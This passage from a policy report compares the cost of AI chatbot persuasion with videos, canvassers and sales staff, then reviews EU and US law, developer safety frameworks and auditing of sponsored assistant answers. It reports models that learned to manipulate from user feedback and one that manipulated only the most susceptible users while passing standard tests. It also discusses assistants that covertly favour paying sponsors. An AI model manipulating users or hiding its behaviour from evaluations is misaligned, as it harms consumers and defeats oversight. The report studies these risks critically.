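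At the experts' median estimate, the video costs about $7 per person persuaded (5 cents divided by 0.007), far less than the chatbot even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect. The chatbot is cheaper only if the video keeps less than about 2 percent of its survey effect when the conversation comes from Prolific, or less than 1.4 percent when it comes from the unpaid Meta advertisement. If the experts' answers were spread around the median in any ordinary way, eleven of the twelve would have to have been far too optimistic for this to be true.

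A more persuasive chatbot doesn't change this comparison much. Even a chatbot one and a half times as persuasive as the video, as in the 2026 benchmark on immigration, would cost less per person persuaded only if the video kept less than 2 to 3 percent of its effect.

The video could also cost less. According to Google, non-skippable YouTube advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand impressions. At those prices, the video would cost between $5 and $16 per supporter even if it kept only 1 percent of its effect. Practitioners who had just paid $50 in an election season probably know better what a campaign pays in October, but a headphone maker advertising in March doesn't compete with presidential candidates for ad space.

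Cutting both effects equally probably underestimates the chatbot's. Much of the video's loss comes from people who don't watch, while someone who clicks on an invitation and types a reply is paying at least some attention. But other causes of loss apply to both, since voters later hear from the other side and survey participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. Chen and colleagues also noticed from the transcripts that Prolific participants engaged more readily with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. Hedrih adds that participants met the AI in a scientific study, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

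The basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the loss. Its open conversation moved voters recruited by email only 44 to 64 percent as far as similar conversations moved people on Prolific, although the two tests differed in other ways and the researchers still paid everyone to take part. If about half of the chatbot's effect remains, each supporter costs $96 to $147, and most of the chatbot's advantage over the video disappears, even under the study's harshest assumption about the video.

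The study calls the whole calculation a bounding exercise and acknowledges both assumptions. It makes sense for research on risk to ask how cheap AI persuasion could be under the most favorable conditions. But the two prices are misleading when quoted without the assumptions, as they are in Hedrih's summary. The $48 to $74 range is close to the least a campaign could expect to pay for a lasting supporter in this way, while $100 is close to the most it would pay for the video.

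The number of people a campaign can win over depends on the same assumption. Of every million people who see the video, 500 become supporters if it keeps 1 percent of its effect, and 7,000 if it keeps 14 percent. Of every million who see the gift-card invitation, about 8,800 have a real conversation, and roughly 440 become supporters if the chatbot keeps its full effect. Prolific is cheaper but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Even if the chatbot talked to all of them, it would produce only 5,500 supporters.

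### What cheaper computing changes

Computing accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68 conversation, or 1.4 percent. The rest bought attention.

The price of computing has fallen quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the price of matching earlier models on six benchmarks fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests fell by factors of 24.5 and 3.2 a year. This makes little difference to a campaign that has to buy its conversations, because even free computing would only reduce the cost per supporter from $74 to $73.

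For the same reason, a campaign would be foolish to save money on the model. The AI that beat the champion debaters wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, about seven times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in the experiment with campaign advertisements. If computing also cost seven times as much, it would come to 35 cents, and the whole conversation would cost $3.98, or 8 percent more. The longer conversation would pay for itself if it raised the effect from 5 points to 5.4.

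### When the audience is already there

If people already use a company's assistant to decide what to buy, the company doesn't have to pay anyone to start the conversation, so computing becomes most of the cost.

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives an idea of the difference. Compared with a neutral chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first, a chatbot told to persuade raised the share of people who chose one by 34.4 percentage points. As an illustration only, if each conversation used 5 cents of computing, the cost per changed choice was

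$0.05 ÷ 0.344 = $0.145

or about 15 cents. The 5 cents comes from the political study, not from the e-book shop, and the other versions of the persuasive chatbot would have cost somewhat more by the same calculation. With "Sponsored" labels and a warning, a changed choice would cost about 17 cents, and with instructions to hide the persuasion about 36 cents.

Changing these choices was cheap partly because little was at stake. Only about a third of participants preferred their free book to $1. If the same share of the changed choices were for books that participants preferred to $1, each of those changes would cost about 44 cents.

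The 15 cents also leaves out what the company spent to win its users. Suppose that attracting and serving a free user costs $10 a year beyond the computing for these conversations. Profound estimates that ChatGPT users each have 0.54 commercial conversations a week, or about 28 a year. Assigning the whole $10 to those conversations adds 36 cents to each and raises the cost of a changed choice to about $1.20. That is probably an overestimate, since people also use the assistant for homework and recipes, and the company would have most of these costs anyway.

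Losing users could be more expensive. If a user is worth $30 and one persuasive conversation in a thousand drives a user away, the expected loss is 3 cents per conversation, and each changed choice costs 23 cents. If one conversation in a hundred does, each changed choice costs about $1. The formula still works, provided the cost of an exposure includes the damage it does.

Even the highest of these figures is far below the $40 that the headphone maker in the earlier examples would pay for a sale. The operator has no reason to pass the saving on, so it would charge as much as competing advertisers would bid and keep the difference. Cheap persuasion may therefore raise an AI company's profits without lowering what sellers pay for a customer.

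Owning the assistant doesn't make every kind of persuasion cheap. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose assistant covertly argued about basic income averaged 65 conversations each. At 5 cents per conversation, the computing cost $3.25 per person. The covert arguments moved votes by an estimated 1 percentage point, so a persuader who had to pay for all the conversations would spend $325 per vote. An operator whose users were chatting anyway would pay only for the extra sentences, a tiny fraction of that. But the effect on votes was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the experiment doesn't establish a price per vote.

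Cheaper computing matters more in the e-book example than in the campaign. If a conversation cost half a cent instead of 5 cents, the cost per changed choice would fall from 15 cents to 1.5 cents.

### Canvassers and callers

The table uses the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to compare the cost of human persuaders' time. It assumes that each conversation took 14 minutes, the median in the first experiment. It covers only hourly pay, leaving out bonuses, preparation and waiting.

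| Persuader | Pay per conversation | Effect, in points on the opinion scale | Pay per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | £2.80 | 4.7 | £0.60 |
| Tournament winners | £5.60 | 7.2 | £0.78 |
| Elite debaters | £7.00 | 8.3 | £0.84 |
| Professional canvassers | £32.67 | 6.9 | £4.73 |

Among the human persuaders, ordinary participants were the least persuasive but cost the least per point, because pay rose more with skill than persuasiveness did. The debaters' costs are much higher when their other payments are included, since bonuses added about £8.50 per conversation and paid research about £13. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points, so even 30 pence of computing per conversation would come to about 2 pence per point.

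These points measure average movement on a scale, not the number of people persuaded. Adding £3 per conversation to pay for the listeners raises the cost per point to £1.23 for ordinary participants and 25 pence for the AI. The AI's cost advantage shrinks from about 26 times to 5. When attention is expensive, the AI's main advantage is that it persuades more per conversation, not that it costs almost nothing to run.

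The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, which is probably well above what canvassing normally costs. At that rate, a ten-minute conversation, the median in the donation experiment, costs £23. The canvassers' firm had previously raised an average of £36.50 from each of 22,583 donors to the same charity, so nearly two in three conversations would have had to produce a donor to cover the canvassers' pay.

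In the donation experiment, the extra 21.3 pence the AI raised per conversation would easily have covered 5 cents of computing. But if the charity had needed to buy its audience at the price of the unpaid Meta invitation, it would have lost money on the AI as well. Participants could give no more than £1, so the experiment can't show what either would earn when people decide how much of their own money to give.

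Campaigns also pay door-to-door canvassers for visits to people who aren't at home. The 2.4-point rise in turnout in the New Haven experiment already includes these people. Suppose a canvasser earns $20 an hour and tries to reach 12 voters in that time. Each attempt costs $1.67, and each extra voter costs $1.67 divided by 0.024, or about $69. Counting only the 27 percent whom the canvassers reached gives the same answer, because each contact costs $6.17 and turnout among those reached rises by nearly 9 points.

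That price is for getting people to vote, and changing whom they vote for is usually harder. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments, cited by Chen and colleagues, refers in its title to the "minimal persuasive effects" of campaign contact in general elections. If the effect were a tenth of the New Haven figure, the same visits would cost about $690 per vote. Longer conversations at the door have durably changed attitudes in other experiments, but they take more of the canvasser's time.

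Phone callers don't have to walk between homes, but they still spend time on people who don't answer. If a campaign pays a caller $20 an hour and the caller reaches five people in that hour, each conversation costs $4. If these calls raised support by 5 points, each supporter gained would cost $80, close to the figure for the chatbot conversations bought through Meta. The figures for the calls are invented, and the cost would double if only half as many people picked up.

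The value of human callers in debt collection depends on the size of the debt. On the Chinese lender's balances of no more than 300 yuan, the human callers' 5-point lead after a year was worth at most 15 yuan, or about $2, per case. The wages for a few calls can easily use that up. On a debt of 10,000 yuan, giving the AI the first few days of calls would lose 1 percent of repayments, or 100 yuan ($14). Human callers are therefore worth paying for those days only if they cost less than $14 per borrower.

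### Shop staff and chatbots

Sales staff have an advantage over canvassers because customers come to them. The salesperson in the earlier example cost $2.50 per conversation. The online retailer's chatbot raised the share of shoppers who bought something by about 1.3 percentage points. It did about as well as human agents, so that figure is a realistic estimate of a salesperson's effect.

If each chatbot conversation cost 5 cents in computing, an extra buyer cost about $3.85. If human agents had the same effect at $2.50 per conversation, an extra buyer would cost $192. Handling three written chats at once would cut that to $64. At a profit of $30 per sale, the shop would make money on the chatbot but lose money on the human agents in both cases, unless the customers they won bought again.

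The comparison favours the chatbot so strongly because the shoppers had already come to the shop with questions. A shop that had to pay $3.63 to start each conversation, as the researchers did on Meta, would spend about $283 per extra buyer with the chatbot and $472 with a human agent handling one chat at a time. Both amounts are more than the price of a $150 pair of headphones, so neither would be worth using to sell them.

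## What law and company rules restrict

Steering a customer who is already talking to an operator's assistant costs the operator only a few cents, so cost won't prevent it. Law and company policy forbid some ways of steering customers, and three versions of the headphone sale show the limits of those rules. In the first, a labelled ad appears below the assistant's answer. In the second, the headphone maker pays the operator to have the assistant favour its headphones in the answer, and nobody tells the commuter. In the third, a sales agent openly works for a shop, and a developer has trained it to maximise purchases using only true statements.

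### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
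3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or in fact do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the ban without meaning to. The guidelines cover systems that learn to manipulate from their training data, or because manipulative replies earn better human ratings. The small Llama model learned to manipulate in this second way when Williams and colleagues trained it on simulated users' feedback. The guidelines also cover systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance on a task. Incidental manipulation generally falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions, so a developer that trained a model on purchases and never tested it for manipulation would have a weak defence.

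The harm condition excludes most shopping. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but its effect on the individual must be significant. If the paid preference leads a million commuters to overspend by $20 each, they lose $20 million in total, but $20 probably isn't a significant harm to any one of them. A regulator could point out that scale and cumulative effects also count, but the Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

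Article 5 also bans exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets poor postcodes with ads for predatory financial products. The models that suggested payday lenders to users who couldn't pay the rent came much closer to that example than a headphone seller would.

Transparent and accurate persuasion falls outside the Article 5 ban, even if it appeals to emotion. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative, provided it complies with Article 5 and with data protection, consumer and platform law. Labelled ads and truthful sales agents are therefore likely to be lawful under Article 5.

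National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2026, the maximum would be $3.5 billion. OpenAI would need more than a year to earn that much from ads at the pace it reached after Cyber Monday.

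### Hidden advertising in the EU

European consumer law covers the paid preference much more directly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. A regulator does not have to show significant harm, only that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. National authorities and courts enforce the directive.

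The directive prohibits hidden advertising, as Net Influencer's *Inside the EU’s Coming Crackdown on Influencer Marketing* points out. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking. It also bans misleading omissions. That ban could cover a chatbot's paid recommendation even if, as an operator might argue, the chatbot's answer isn't a search result, because most buyers would want to know that the product's maker had paid for it.

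The EU's Court of Justice has held that even correct information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A court could apply this rule to an assistant that mentions the drawbacks of every product except the sponsor's. The rule would be harder to apply to a shop's own agent, because customers expect a shop to praise what it sells.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to label ads and identify who is behind them. It also bans manipulative interfaces, except where consumer or data protection law already covers the practice. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, so it is unclear whether these rules apply to a private conversation with an assistant.

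### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation to replace the 2005 directive. Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would apply to every trader with an online interface, whether or not the trader runs a platform. The Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements and fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

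The proposal's list of 62 banned practices includes ten manipulative designs, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech magazine CIOtrends. Two of these designs are creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. A sales agent that invented a shortage of headphones would break a specific rule, and an authority would not have to prove the effect on each buyer.

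Articles 26 and 27 cover automated systems that make contracts for consumers. When first using such a system, the consumer would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds, or none. A duty to provide information is meant to stop these systems from becoming "double agents" that secretly serve someone other than their user. The articles would apply to an agent that buys the headphones, even if the commuter approves each purchase, but apparently not to an assistant that only recommends a pair.

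The proposal is weaker on products that try to keep people talking. It treats continued use of a service as a commercial decision, so it could in principle cover a companion app that makes users feel guilty about saying goodbye. But for addictive features, including some AI interactions, it mostly requires an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the Commission considered turning such features off by default and rejected the idea partly to avoid disrupting business models. She warns that companies could use the off switch to defend manipulation.

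Experts also disagree about whom the proposal would protect. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects to its test for vulnerability, which counts a circumstance only if it is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Tiredness or loneliness might not qualify, although an assistant could detect either in a conversation and adjust its sales pitch.

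None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expected the Act could enter into force by late 2027. Under the proposal, it would apply 12 months later, so companies probably won't have to comply before late 2028.

### American rules on deception and endorsements

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertisements applies this test to ads that look like independent content, even when all their product claims are true.

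The FTC's Endorsement Guides also call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that would affect how people judge the endorsement. Since a 2023 revision, the guides have covered endorsers that only appear to be a person or institution, which could include an AI assistant. That year, FTC staff wrote in a post called *The Luring Test* that people should know if an AI product is steering them because of a commercial relationship. The post isn't binding, but it is consistent with the older rules. An undisclosed paid preference is therefore very probably deceptive under American law.

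The truthful sales agent would be hard to challenge as deceptive unless an omission made its true statements misleading. The FTC could instead call it unfair, but would then have to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. Showing that consumers couldn't avoid the injury would be difficult, because a shopper can usually close the window and look elsewhere. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 itself, which weakens the deterrent. State attorneys general can bring cases under similar state laws.

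### Laws that make chatbots identify themselves

Several American states require some chatbots to disclose that they are not human:

- California's 2019 law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A clear disclosure protects the operator.
- Utah requires businesses to disclose the use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. For mental health chatbots, a separate 2025 law also requires them to identify any advertisement in the conversation and disclose who sponsored it.
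- Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to disclose a chatbot if a reasonable consumer might take it for a person.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty for systems that interact with people. *EuroCommerce seeks ad exemption from EU AI disclosure rules* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the Act's transparency rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and that European retailers had asked to exempt AI-generated ads that aren't meant to deceive.

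Except for Utah's rule on mental health chatbots, these laws do little about the paid preference, because they don't require the operator to say who has paid for a recommendation. The laws matter more for a sales agent that contacts customers first.

### The three cases compared

The table applies the rules to the three headphone sales. It assumes that the labelled ad is accurate.

| Rule | Labelled ad | Undisclosed paid preference | Truthful sales agent |
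|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Allowed | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Allowed in most cases |
| EU consumer law | Allowed | Almost certainly banned | Allowed unless its omissions mislead or it pressures buyers |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Allowed | Almost certainly banned | Unclear |
| FTC Act | Allowed | Very probably deceptive | Allowed unless its omissions mislead or it is unfair |
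| State chatbot laws | Little effect | Rarely require disclosure of the payment | Some require it to say that it is AI |

Disclosure could make the paid preference lawful, but it isn't clear whether a "Sponsored" label on one pair of headphones would be enough if the payment also affected what the assistant wrote about the others. Qiu and Mei point out that an assistant might also favour a product without any payment, because the platform favours its own products or an outsider has manipulated the web pages the assistant reads. The answer could look the same in all three cases, but they see paid preference as a matter for disclosure rules, favouring the platform's own products as one for competition law, and manipulation by outsiders as one for platform security.

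The law is least settled on AI sales agents that make only true statements. It has long allowed human salespeople to choose true statements for their effect, but an AI agent can learn from millions of conversations which ones work on, for example, a tired customer. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes treating it as a breach of professional diligence when a trader exploits this kind of digital advantage. Regulators could then challenge the agent without finding a false statement, but they would still need to distinguish exploitation from good service.

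### Developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability requires. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model's persuasion from low to critical, and promised not to release a model that was still rated high after safeguards. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

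OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks when it revised the framework in April 2025. Under the new version, it tracked only risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations.

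Critics objected in Fortune that month. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people who know little about AI. OpenAI has a reasonable case that persuasion rarely causes sudden catastrophe, but the change removed a published test that could have blocked a release. In principle, the Model Spec restricts steering users, including through selective emphasis, but it sets no measured level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must stop.

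In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how the company can test for this. Ordinary selling falls far below the threshold. Because the framework is built around misuse, it also fits awkwardly when the company that runs the assistant is doing the persuading.

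So neither framework would have restricted the truthful sales agent. Both are voluntary, and a developer can change its own thresholds, as OpenAI did in its revision.

### Rules on political campaigning

Usage policies govern what customers may do with a model, and they restrict its use in politics more than its use in shopping. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similarly broad ban in September 2025 to allow a wider range of legitimate political work. It still prohibits uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for campaigns.

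OpenAI's training service also rejected El and Zou's election material but accepted their sales material. A business can therefore pay to make a model better at selling, while the same rules would stop a campaign from paying to make one better at winning votes.

Developers enforce these policies by blocking requests and closing accounts. They can't do either once someone has downloaded an open model, such as the small Llama that Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The policies also bind customers rather than the developer. Anthropic restricts itself separately, through its pledge to keep Claude free of ads.

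### What an auditor would need

Qiu and Mei argue that auditors should be able to identify a commercial intervention, estimate its influence and contest it. An outside auditor who suspects that a company paid for an assistant to favor its products would first need to see the assistant's instructions. If the preference comes from an instruction, the auditor can estimate its influence by running the same requests with and without that instruction.

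Detecting a rise from 10 to 11 percent takes about 14,400 runs of each version, by the formula used earlier for lift tests. At 5 cents a run, the test would cost about $1,440, so the main obstacle is access. The auditor should also record which rival products the assistant leaves out. Qiu and Mei warn that existing measures of answer quality detect distorted facts but not omitted alternatives.

An auditor needs more than the assistant's instructions if the operator has influenced what the assistant reads. Many assistants search for documents before they answer, and a payment could move a sponsor's pages up the search results. The model might then summarise the results faithfully and still favour the sponsor. To detect this, the auditor would need the search index and the ranking scores, which Qiu and Mei say outsiders usually can't get. With a shopping agent, the auditor would also need to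 know why it chose one shop's tool over another's, because the agent may never see products from the shops it didn't choose.

A preference that comes from training is harder to isolate, because deleting an instruction doesn't remove it. The auditor would need to know what the developer rewarded, including any clicks, purchases or time spent. Ideally, they would compare the assistant with a version trained without those rewards, but the developer may never have made one. Without that comparison, a preference for one brand could equally reflect the brand's popularity in the training data.

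Logs of real conversations would show what test accounts miss. The model that manipulated only the most susceptible 2 percent of simulated users looked normal on standard tests, and an auditor posing as an average commuter would probably have found nothing wrong. If the logs were linked to purchases, returns and complaints, an auditor could check whether a truthful sales agent sells differently to people who seem lonely or short of money. The logs would also contain a lot of private information, so an auditor might have to analyse them inside the company's own systems and take away only totals.

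Regulators can demand much of this material in an investigation, but academics and journalists depend on what companies choose to share. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants regulators to require regular independent audits, make companies separate the staff who optimise ads from those who align the model, and ban paid influence over answers. It also cites California's SB 942 as a legal basis to build on, but that law's disclosure rules cover AI-generated images, video and audio, not a chatbot's text. A ban on paid influence would be easier to audit than a disclosure rule, because an auditor would only need to establish that a sponsor's payment affected an answer, without also judging whether the label explained it well enough.
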